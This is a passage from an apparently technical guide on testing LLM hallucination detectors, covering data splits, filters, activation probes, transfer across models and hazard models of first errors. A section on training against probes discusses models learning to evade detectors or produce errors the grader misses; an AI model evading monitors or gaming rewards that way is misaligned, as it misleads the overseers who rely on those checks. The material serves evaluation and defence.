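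Support labels don't go out of date in this way, because the source stays the same. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues found that models tended to follow an outdated passage even when they would otherwise have given the current answer, so their answers were supported by the passage but false. A tester who uses correctness labels should record the date of each label and recheck or remove questions whose answers can change.

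### Keeping related claims on one side

If a detector learns from labelled examples, the tester has to set some examples aside for the final test. The simplest method is to assign claims at random, but this lets information about the test claims leak into training.

Suppose a model writes 100 biographies with 30 claims each. Fifty are about obscure people, and 24 of the 30 claims in each are false. The other fifty are about famous people, and 3 of the 30 claims in each are false. The tester randomly puts 24 claims from each biography in the training set and the other 6 in the test set. A detector could then use only the person's name and flag a test claim if most of the training claims about that person were false.

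On average, the test set contains 270 false claims, and the detector flags 240 of them along with 60 true ones. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 89% and its AUC is 0.85. But it can't distinguish a false claim from a true one in the same biography, and it does no better than chance on people who weren't in the training set. A probe can also rely on the person's identity, because a model's hidden states usually contain that information.

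The remedy is to split the data by person, so that all claims about one person are on the same side. A probe may still learn general signs that a model has little information about its subject, which is legitimate because those signs can also help it judge claims about new people.

Keeping all claims from a response in the same split isn't enough if several responses cover the same subject, because two models' biographies of one person will often contain the same claim in different words. Niu and colleagues handled this well in RAGTruth by choosing 450 inputs for the test set and keeping all six responses to each input together. Obeso and colleagues likewise reserved the same 2,000 long-form prompts for testing every model.

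Their split has two weaker points. First, they removed the test prompts from the training pool but do not describe removing other questions on the same topic. LongFact++ has 20 questions per topic, and they drew 8,000 training prompts from a pool of about 22,000 for each main model. A test question from one of those topics would therefore have about seven related questions in a single model's training data. Second, they split TriviaQA separately for each model but trained their main probes on text from all the models. A test question for one Llama model may therefore have appeared in training with another Llama model's answer. If the two models tend to know the same things, that answer's label is a strong clue to the test answer's label.

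They also tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations they never used in training. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.87 there, the same as on LongFact, so shared topics probably don't explain much of its long-form performance. They didn't run a similar check for the TriviaQA overlap.

The tester should also separate the validation set, used to choose thresholds and other settings, from the test set by person or topic. If both sets contain claims about the same people, a threshold chosen on the validation set will work better on the test set than on claims about new people.

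### Filters that make a test easier

To build their TriviaQA set, Obeso and colleagues had each model answer every question five times. They kept a question only if all five answers were correct or all five were wrong. This gives clearer labels, but it removes most of the questions on which the model was unsure. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that a question survives is

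$$p^5 + (1-p)^5$$

That is 77% when $p$ is 0.95, 33% when $p$ is 0.8, and only 6% when $p$ is 0.5.

The five-out-of-five filter can raise a detector's AUC substantially. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, where the model has a 95% chance of answering each of the first 400 correctly, a 50% chance for each of the next 300, and a 5% chance for each of the last 300. A detector might have access to these exact chances and score each answer by its chance of being wrong. If the test includes one answer to every question, the detector's AUC is 0.91, because its score can't separate right from wrong answers to the questions with a 50% chance. After the filter, its AUC is 0.999.

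The filter particularly helps methods that compare repeated answers. Every correct answer in the filtered set comes from a question that the model got right five times in a row, so the semantic entropy for that question is usually close to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.91 on this set and 0.72 on LongFact. The filter doesn't explain the whole gap, since a one-line answer is also easier to judge than one detail in a long response.

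Obeso and colleagues also balanced the set so that half the answers were wrong. Balancing doesn't bias AUC, but it changes precision. A detector that catches 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers has a precision of 89% in a balanced set. If only 10% of answers were hallucinated, the same detector's precision would be 47%.

A filter can also depend on which errors the labellers found. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on solutions to mathematics problems, with GPT-5 and o3 marking the faulty tokens. The test includes solutions that have marked tokens, and solutions that reach the right answer and have no marked tokens. It leaves out solutions that reach a wrong answer but have no marked tokens. These contain an error that two strong models failed to locate, so they are probably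 among the hardest for a detector too.

Removing refusals is easier to justify, because a refusal usually makes no factual claim. The tester should still report how many examples each filter removed, and have people label a random sample of the removed examples that do make claims. Scoring the detector on that sample shows how much the filter raised the detector's results.

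## Testing probes that read a model's internal activations

A linear probe turns a token's hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into a probability $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For example, $z = 0$ gives a probability of 0.5, and $z = 2$ gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels, but leaves the language model unchanged.

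A probe can easily have too many weights for its training data. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and Han and colleagues trained their probe for that model on 3,374 claims. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually separate the training claims perfectly, even if the labels are random. A high score on the training claims is therefore no evidence that the probe works, and training has to limit overfitting. Han and colleagues penalise large weights in a way that sets most of them to zero. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compresses each hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting the probe. Across four models, this cut the gap between training and test AUC from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01.

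### Reading finished claims or tokens as they appear

Han and colleagues wait until the response is complete, then use GPT-4o-mini to split it into self-contained claims. They run each claim through a language model separately, and the probe reads the hidden state of the claim's last token. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can cover the whole claim. For Llama-3.1-8B, validation AUC was 0.80 with the last token, 0.77 with the second-last and 0.55 with the first.

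This design takes the claim out of the response and runs it through the model again, so the hidden state reflects how the model processes the finished claim as input. If the model was uncertain between three birthdays when it wrote one of them, that uncertainty may not show up in the new hidden state. The scores are also available only after the response has ended, and splitting the response into claims adds computation and errors.

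Obeso and colleagues' probe reads each token's hidden state as the model generates it, at a layer 95% of the way through the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each entity gets the highest score among its tokens. Their test counts only the entities the annotator marked, so it ignores high scores on ordinary words between entities, which a reader watching highlighted text would see as false alarms. A tester who plans to highlight every high-scoring token should also report how often the probe flags words outside the marked spans.

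### The span-maximum loss and what adapters add

Labels cover whole spans, and a span is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the token "02" is wrong. Training each token separately would teach the probe to give "born" and "in" high scores as well. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine a loss over tokens with a loss over spans:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} c_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\Big(y_s,\ \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

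The first sum covers all tokens $i$, and the second covers all marked spans $s$. The label $y$ is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound, and tokens outside every span count as sound. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The factor $c_i$ is 10 inside a span and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words would otherwise outweigh the entities. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which moves the emphasis from single tokens to the highest-scoring token in each span.

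Suppose the probe scores the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and the span is hallucinated. The token losses, before multiplying by $c_i$, add up to about 6.4, mostly because of "born" and "in". The span loss is only 0.22 because one high-scoring token is enough to keep it low. If the span were not hallucinated, the span loss would be 1.61, and training would push down the score of "02".

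Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices inserted into the layers below the probe. Training the adapters can change the hidden states to make hallucinations easier to detect, but this also changes what the model writes. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The third column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answer to the original's, and the fourth gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

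| Version | AUC on LongFact | Preferred to original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, default setting | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, strong KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The KL penalty raises the training loss when the adapted model's token probabilities differ from the original's. Obeso and colleagues recommend it because it lowers AUC by only 0.004 and removes the damage to the model's answers. However, their main detection results come from the default setting, which produced clearly worse answers. A tester should measure both detection and writing quality on the version that will be used. Another option is to run the adapters on a second copy of the model that only reads the text, which leaves the writing unchanged but requires a second pass.

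### What the two tests found

Han and colleagues trained probes on claims from LongFact responses, which cover many subjects, and tested them on claims from biographies of 30 people. The number of claims varied by model, from 1,508 to 4,469 for training and from about 1,600 to 2,100 for testing. They also applied the same probes to biographies written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives AUCs.

| Model that the probe reads | Biographies by that model | Biographies by GPT-4o-mini |
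|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Using a model more than 100 times as large raised AUC by only 0.03 when each probe was tested on its own model's text. This trend is weak because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01 and the models wrote different claims. The gain on GPT-4o-mini's text is clearer, at 0.08.

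A retrieval verifier produced the labels for all these results. Han and colleagues also tested on the human-labelled biographies published with FActScore, where AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.73 on InstructGPT's text, 0.70 on ChatGPT's and 0.63 on Perplexity's. Perplexity could search the web, so some of its errors may come from misleading pages, and a probe is less likely to detect those errors than invented details. The human labels therefore support the finding that the probes detect a real signal, though a modest one.

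Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for their two main models on about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. These are the results on 1,000 LongFact prompts, with recall measured at the threshold that wrongly flags 10% of sound entities.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B: AUC | Recall | Llama-3.3-70B: AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
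| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

At that threshold, a response with 50 sound entities would contain about five false alarms, and the best probe would miss more than a quarter of the hallucinations. The advantage over simpler methods was smaller on short answers. On TriviaQA, the linear probe for the 8B model scored 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 for plain token entropy.

They then tried using a probe to decide when the model should stop answering. Llama-3.3-70B answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, while accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct answers fell from about 212 to 96.

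| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. If one wrong answer does as much harm as one correct answer does good, the harm and good from the remaining answers roughly cancel out. That is far better than the result without the probe, but about the same as declining every question. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical for real use. The trial is still a useful example for testers because it measures what users would gain and lose, which an AUC of 0.90 doesn't show.

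### Why the two sets of AUCs are not comparable

Han and colleagues scored rewritten claims, with labels from a verifier that checks Wikipedia, while Obeso and colleagues scored names, dates and other entities, with labels from Claude and a web search. A claim such as "Vovin's work has been influential" has no counterpart among the entities, and may be harder to judge than a date. The gap between 0.76 and 0.90 therefore does not by itself show that scoring tokens works better.

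The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Han and colleagues trained on LongFact subjects and tested on biographies, using a different verifier for each. Obeso and colleagues drew training and test prompts from the same collections and used the same annotator for both, so their probe could benefit from learning the annotator's habits. They also had much more training data, and their probe could use the whole response up to each token.

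A fair comparison needs the same responses and labels for every detector. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) leaves claim-level probes out of its token-level comparison because a single score per claim doesn't fit a task with a label for every token. It works better to convert token scores into claim scores. Han and colleagues' pipeline records which stretch of the response each claim came from, so a tester can take the highest token score in that stretch and compare both kinds of detector on claim labels.

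Tests that look identical can produce different numbers. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes on the data that Obeso and colleagues released. They report an AUC of 0.90 for a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B and LongFact, where Obeso and colleagues report 0.84. That difference is larger than the 0.05 gain that Liang and Wang report for their nonlinear probe over their linear one. For each of these two probes, their AUC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places, which suggests that one column is a copying error. Before claiming an improvement, a tester should rerun the older probe in the same code and check that it roughly reproduces the published result.

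### New topics and new kinds of claim

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of transfer in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, comparing 18 methods on nine datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-4-mini. All but one of the trained methods learned from a single dataset of short claims based on PopQA, a set of simple questions such as which sport someone plays. The other eight datasets include claims from long responses, claims written by people, and statements in 25 languages. Every method received only the claim, as in Han and colleagues' design.

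Vazhentsev and colleagues also propose their own probe, INTRA. In each of the model's middle layers, it averages the token hidden states using learned weights and applies a linear classifier to the result. It then puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale and combines them with a regression fitted on a separate part of the training data.

The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B. "Sequence probability", the probability the model assigns to the claim's words, needs no training. WildHallucinations and UHead contain claims from long responses, and the template sets contain statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". The last two columns are averages.

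| Method | PopQA (training source) | WildHallucinations | UHead | Three template sets | All eight new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.782 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.803 | 0.708 |
| Linear probe on layer 16 | 0.886 | 0.676 | 0.635 | 0.743 | 0.679 |
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.735 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.762 |
| Asking the model for a verdict | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.728 | 0.878 | 0.749 |

The linear probe beat sequence probability by 0.10 on new claims from its training source but did worse by 0.03 on the other datasets. A tester who had only the PopQA results would have chosen the wrong method for those other datasets.

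INTRA kept its lead on average, but much of that lead comes from the template sets, which Vazhentsev and colleagues consider saturated. They suspect that years of reuse have shaped the methods to fit these sets. On the two sets of claims from long responses, INTRA and sequence probability both average 0.70, which gives little reason to choose INTRA, the more complicated method, for checking long responses. On the human-labelled claims of AVeriTeC, the linear probe scored 0.629 and sequence probability 0.674, but that set has only 349 claims, so the difference could be due to chance.

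The ranking of the probes also changed with the model. One simple probe uses the difference between the average hidden states of true and false claims. Over the nine datasets, it averaged 0.733 on Phi-4-mini, the best result for that model, but 0.587 on Ministral-8B, close to the worst. INTRA averaged 0.695 on Phi-4-mini and 0.728 on Ministral-8B. Results from one model are therefore a poor basis for choosing a probe for another. None of the probes came close to GPT-4.1, which averaged 0.840 when asked to judge the claims without a search.

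Other work also finds that transfer is uneven. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) concludes that detectors trained on one domain don't carry over to others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on one form of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. Training on all the kinds of data together gave high scores on every kind. This suggests that narrow training data causes much of the problem, and may explain why Obeso and colleagues' probes, which were trained on thousands of topics, performed no worse on unseen medical questions.

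A probe's performance also depends on the format of the text it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short TriviaQA answers or long responses. When tested on long responses, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUC than those trained on long responses, and training on more short answers didn't close the gap. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long responses lost less than 0.05. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but a tester can't assume that a probe trained on them will work on long text.

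To measure transfer, a tester can train the probe on every kind of text except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each kind has been left out once. The tester should report the result for each kind separately, because an average could hide one on which the probe does worse than chance.

### Text from other models

A probe can be used on another model's output, but not by applying its weights directly to that model's hidden states. *CHORD* (2026) tried this with three models of about 8 billion parameters whose hidden states have the same length, and detection fell to nearly random. Each model learns its own way of representing information during training, so the hundredth number in a Llama hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth number in a Qwen one.

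The other way is to pass the text through the model that the probe was trained on. Han and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues got all their cross-model results this way. Rathmayr and colleagues based their whole design on it: a separate "observer" model processes the source documents, the question and the response, and a linear probe takes as input the average of the observer's hidden states over the response's tokens. They trained and tested on RAGTruth's human labels, with one label per response. AUC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Leaving a generating model's responses out of the training data lowered AUC by about 0.02.

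These figures pool six generating models and three tasks, so, as with the pooled AUCs on SALT, a probe can score well by recognising the task or the style of a weak model. For summaries alone, AUC was between 0.77 and 0.84. Testers should report AUC for each task and each generating model as well as overall.

The observer's size made little difference here, although it made a clear difference when Han and colleagues tested on GPT-4o-mini's biographies. This is probably because RAGTruth tests whether a response follows from a source given to the observer. Judging an unsourced biography requires factual knowledge, and larger models have more of it. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did better throughout, and that all probes did worse on text written by larger models. They suggest that a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some of a larger model's correct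 statements. Han and colleagues' results partly conflict with this, since their probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.77 on text from the 405B model and 0.74 on text from the 8B model itself.

The evidence on probes comes from open-weight models, mostly released in 2024 and early 2025, and most of them are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, so they have to run its text through a second model, called an observer, and probe the observer's activations. The observer may encode much less knowledge than the model that wrote the text. Published results on text from GPT-4o-mini or the original ChatGPT don't establish how well this works on text from newer models, so a tester needs labelled claims from the current model.

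### Choosing the layer, token and other settings

Testers should choose the layer and token position on validation data, but validation data from the training source can be a poor guide. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on different ranges of layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the average over the eight datasets other than PopQA.

| Layers | AUC on PopQA | AUC on the new datasets |
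|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.849 | 0.629 |
| 11–22 | 0.893 | 0.762 |
| 24–32 | 0.867 | 0.657 |

On PopQA, the late layers look almost as good as the middle ones. On new datasets, they are worse by about 0.10.

Han and colleagues saw something similar when they reversed their main experiment, training on biographies and testing on LongFact. Validation AUC peaked at 0.86 at layer 26, while AUC on the new subjects peaked at 0.71 at layer 14. They split their validation data by claim instead of by person, so late layers may have scored higher partly because they made the person easy to recognise. Validation data should include new subjects and, if possible, at least one different kind of text.

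No single layer is best in every setting. Obeso and colleagues placed their probe at 95% of the model's depth and still got good results on long text, perhaps because the probe reads tokens in context and has far more training data. They don't report a comparison with middle layers for this task.

Each extra setting tried on the test data makes the best result look slightly too good. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, but chose the number of compressed dimensions on the test data. In all, they scored about 944 configurations on the test data. To estimate the effect for one group of 84 combinations, they picked the best on a random half of the test data, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 400 times. The estimated overstatement was only 0.002 in AUC, but it could be much larger with a small test set or with settings that differ more.

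The tester should also train the probe several times to see how much the results vary. Probes with adapters start from random values, so each run should use a different random seed. Changing the seed has almost no effect on plain logistic regression, which has a single best solution, so the tester should instead draw a different set of training topics for each run. Han and colleagues trained on between 25 and 75 topics, few enough for the choice of topics to affect the results.

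Numerical precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each value, can also affect a probe's results. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used one precision for training and another for testing, AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Compressing a model to use fewer computing resources could cause the same problem, so the final test should use the software and settings planned for real use.

### Testing again after training against a probe

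Probes take little enough compute to serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model trained this way can earn a high score either by hallucinating less or by producing hallucinations that the probe misses, and the probe's scores alone can't show which happened.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that read the internal activations of Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds checkable spans in a response, and a second estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the second probe flags a span, the model keeps, retracts or corrects the statement. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores form part of the training reward. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini 2.5 Pro with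 web search.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer errors in its first attempt. Another 13 points came from successful retractions and corrections. The remaining 35 came from inserting those retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the text that followed. The 58% also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and using the reward probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The 58% therefore measures a system with probes running throughout, and is little evidence of how truthful the trained model is without them.

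To guard against evasion during training, Prasad and colleagues had the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's responses. The trained model therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states, although it could still learn wording that misled the probes. The number of checkable statements per response stayed at about 63, so the model hadn't simply become vague. The researchers found no sign of evasion but warn that longer training might produce it.

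The hallucination probe had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. On the trained model's responses, at a fixed threshold of 0.7, its precision was 85% and its recall 56%. These figures don't show how much worse the probe performed, because Prasad and colleagues give no AUC for the second setting. The spans in that setting also came from another probe instead of Gemini, and that probe introduces errors. The comparison still shows that a validation AUC can't replace a test under working conditions.

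The larger weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and counted the hallucinations at the end. If the model learned to make errors that Gemini overlooks, both the reward and the final result would improve. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which training a model against a detector either improved the model's behaviour or only taught it to evade the detector, depending on the details of the training. In one of these studies, models learned to evade linear probes but not probes that combine tokens by attention or by taking the maximum.

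After such training, a tester should collect new responses from both the original and the trained model, and have people or an unrelated verifier label a random sample of claims from each. The sample must include claims that the probe scores as sound, because hallucinations that evade the probe would be among them. For example, if hallucinations fell from 20% to 8% of claims according to the probe, but only to 15% according to the new labels, then less than half of the apparent improvement is real, and the probe needs retraining on the new responses before anyone relies on it as a monitor.

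## Testing estimates of when the first false statement appears

A probe scores each claim or token separately. A system that interrupts a response at its first error needs a slightly different estimate, the probability that the next claim is false given that every earlier claim was true. A test of these estimates excludes claims that come after the first error.

### Hazard and survival

Number the claims in a response 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $K$ be the number of the first false one. The hazard at claim $k$ is

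$$h(k) = P(K = k \mid K \ge k)$$

The survival probability is the chance that the first $k$ claims are all sound:

$$S(k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\big(1-h(j)\big)$$

The first error falls exactly on claim $k$ with probability $h(k)\,S(k-1)$. Here is an invented response with five claims.

| Claim | Hazard | No error so far | First error here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.048 |
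| 3 | 0.10 | 0.812 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.731 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.585 | 0.146 |

The chance of at least one error in the five claims is 1 − 0.585, or about 42%, although no single hazard is above 20%.

The hazard at a claim is the chance that it is false given that every earlier claim in the response was true, and it can be very different from the overall chance that the claim is false. Suppose half of a model's responses are about familiar subjects, where 2% of claims are false, and half are about obscure ones, where 40% are false, and that errors within a response are independent. Across all responses, the first and tenth claims each have a 21% chance of being false. The hazard also starts at 21%, but it falls to 16% at the second claim, 7% at the fifth and 2.5% at the tenth. By the tenth claim, nearly all the responses about obscure subjects have already had an error, so the hazard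 is calculated almost entirely from responses about familiar subjects. A tester who noticed that 21% of tenth claims are false might wrongly conclude that a hazard estimate of 2.5% was far too low.

### Fitting a hazard model with one row per claim

Ordinary logistic regression can fit a model of when the first false claim appears. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) explains the method for medical data, where each patient has one row for every period they start without having had the event. For hallucinations, each response has one row per claim, up to and including the first false claim.

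| Response | Claim | Probe score | First error here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

Response A has five claims, but the last two get no row because the third is false. Response B has two claims, neither of them false, so it contributes only zeros. In survival analysis, response B is called censored because its record stops before a false claim appears.

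The model for claim $k$ of response $i$ is

$$\log\frac{h_{ik}}{1-h_{ik}} = \alpha_k + \beta x_{ik}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the probe score, $\beta$ is its weight and $\alpha_k$ sets the baseline for that position in the response. If $\alpha_k$ is −4 and $\beta$ is 3, a probe score of 0.1 gives a hazard of 2.4% and a score of 0.8 gives 16.8%. Rows from the same response look like repeated measurements that would break the regression's assumptions. But the probability of a whole record is a product of one factor per row, $1-h$ for each sound claim and $h$ for the first false one, and this is the same quantity that logistic regression maximises. As Suresh and colleagues point out, the method therefore doesn't assume that the rows are independent.

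A probe score changes from claim to claim, and *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* sets out the same model for predictors that vary over time. There are no probe scores before the response starts, so the model can't use them to forecast the chance that ten claims will all be sound. That forecast has to rely on what is known at the start, such as the prompt. The tester should also say whether $x_{ik}$ comes from claim $k$ or from the claim before it. If it comes from the claim before, the model has to predict a claim that does not exist yet, which is harder than judging one the reader may already have seen.

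The probe scores in the rows must come from responses that the probe was not trained on. Otherwise, the regression would give the probe score too much weight.

Late positions have few rows, because most responses have ended or included a false statement by then. The tester can group positions into intervals that share a baseline, such as one value for claims 11 to 15. Suresh and colleagues use validation data to choose the number of intervals.

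The baseline can matter a lot. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a model of this form to 84,540 runs in which a language model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The language model took the small reward at the very start in 6.2% of the runs, but the average hazard over the remaining steps was below 1%. Assuming one constant hazard would therefore have given badly wrong estimates for both the start and the remaining steps.

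### When a response ends without an error

In that experiment, every run in which the model kept waiting lasted 20 steps. *Time-To-Inconsistency* likewise sets a maximum number of conversation rounds in advance. But an ordinary response has no fixed length, and where it ends may be related to the risk of error.

Treating the end of a response as censoring assumes that responses that stop at a given claim would have had the same hazard afterwards as those that continue. But a model may write a short answer because it has little information about the subject, in which case any further claims would have been unusually likely to be false. Statisticians call this informative censoring. No test on the data can rule it out, because the further claims were never written. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* makes the same point about patients who die of one cause before another could occur.

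For many purposes, it doesn't matter what the model would have written if the response had continued. A finished response can't acquire a false statement later, so its ending is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event being studied, here the first false statement. According to *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, treating competing events as censoring makes the event being studied look more common than it is.

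Suppose the hazard is 5% at every claim, and a response that is still free of errors has a 10% chance of ending after each claim. The survival formula gives a 64% chance of an error within 20 claims (1 − 0.95²⁰). Yet only 33% of the responses have an error by that point, because most of them end much sooner. To get the second figure, let $g(i)$ be the chance that a response ends after claim $i$, given that it has had no error:

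$$F(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} h(j)\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}\big(1-h(i)\big)\big(1-g(i)\big)$$

The 64% is an estimate of what would happen if every response ran to 20 claims, and it is right only if where a response ends is unrelated to its risk of a false statement. The same fitted hazards give 33% for the responses that users receive, so the tester has to choose the formula that fits the question.

A response cut off by a token limit differs from one that ended on its own, because the model would have continued. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) make this distinction for mathematics problems in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*. They treat finishing with a correct answer and finishing with a wrong one as competing events, and a response still running at the limit as censored. In one of their examples, a model answered the same question in separate attempts correctly after 1,478 tokens, wrongly after 3,032 tokens,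 and not at all by the limit of 4,096. In a test of first errors, the competing events would be a false claim and an ending without one, and only the cut-off responses would be censored.

### A rate of 0.0044 per token in RAGTruth

The onset rate that Itkin estimated on RAGTruth shows how a hazard can go wrong when someone applies it to whole responses. If each token has a 0.0044 chance of starting the first hallucination, the share of 120-token responses with a hallucination should be

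$$1 - (1 - 0.0044)^{120} \approx 0.41$$

Responses in the test split average a little over 120 tokens, and 943 of the 2,700 (35%) contain a hallucination. A constant rate of about 0.0036 per token would fit that share.

One reason for the gap is that the rate also counts hallucinated passages after the first in a response. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, counted 6,857 hallucinated passages in responses from RAGTruth's four open models, of which 3,479 were the first in their response. Including the later passages raises the estimate because a response with one hallucination is more likely than average to have another. If the rate stayed the same after the first error, including them would not bias the estimate, since the calculation also includes the non-hallucinated tokens between passages.

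The share of responses with an error is also lower when risk varies between responses. Suppose half of the responses have an error rate of 0.0010 per token and half have 0.0078, so the average is still 0.0044. Over 120 tokens, 11% of the first half and 61% of the second half will contain an error, or 36% overall. The share of responses with a hallucination differs about as widely between the models in RAGTruth.

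Variation in length also lowers the share of responses with an error. With a constant rate of 0.0044 per token and an equal mix of 40-token and 200-token responses, 37% would have an error, although the average length is still 120 tokens.

Finally, the rate comes from the training split and the 35% from the test split, which seems to be slightly cleaner. Itkin's transition rates imply that about 4.5% of training tokens are hallucinated, compared with 4.2% in the test split. These numbers don't show how much each cause contributes. A tester can avoid the problem by dropping all tokens after the first onset and by letting the hazard depend on the task and on the model that wrote the response.

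### Comparing predicted hazards with outcomes

To check calibration, the tester takes every claim in the test set that had no error before it, groups these claims by predicted hazard, and compares the expected and observed numbers of first errors in each group.

| Average predicted hazard | Claims | Expected first errors | Observed first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 19 |
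| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 11 |

The low predictions are about right, but the highest ones are nearly twice as large as they should be. A second comparison should group the claims by position. If the true hazard falls from 21% to 2.5%, as in the example with familiar and obscure subjects, a model with a constant hazard can predict the right total while predicting too low a hazard at the start and too high a hazard later.

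Small errors in the hazard add up over a long response. If the true hazard is 2% per claim and the model predicts 3%, the difference may be hard to see in a table like the one above. But over 30 claims, the predicted chance of an error is 60% and the true chance is 45%. The tester should therefore also compare the predicted and observed shares of responses with an error by, for example, claims 5, 10 and 20, using the formula that allows for endings. If the model includes probe scores, the tester has to use a version without them for this comparison, because the scores are not available at the start of a response.

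Suresh and colleagues recommend two summary measures for such forecasts. The AUC at claim 20 is the chance that a response with an error by claim 20 had a higher predicted risk than a response without one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for none. They also compare the Brier score with that of a model that gives every response the same risk, to show how much the predictors improve the forecast.

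In medical data, both measures need weights to account for patients who left the study early. Complete responses don't need weights if the forecast is about the text as written, because their outcomes are known. For example, a response that ended at claim 8 without an error has none by claim 20. The outcome is unknown only for responses cut off by a token limit.

### How long an alarm takes

A monitor that checks text as it appears needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Itkin treats this as a change-point problem, in which measurements of the text follow one distribution before the first false statement and another from that point on. The monitor can use only the tokens so far, and it should raise an alarm soon after the change, with few alarms before it.

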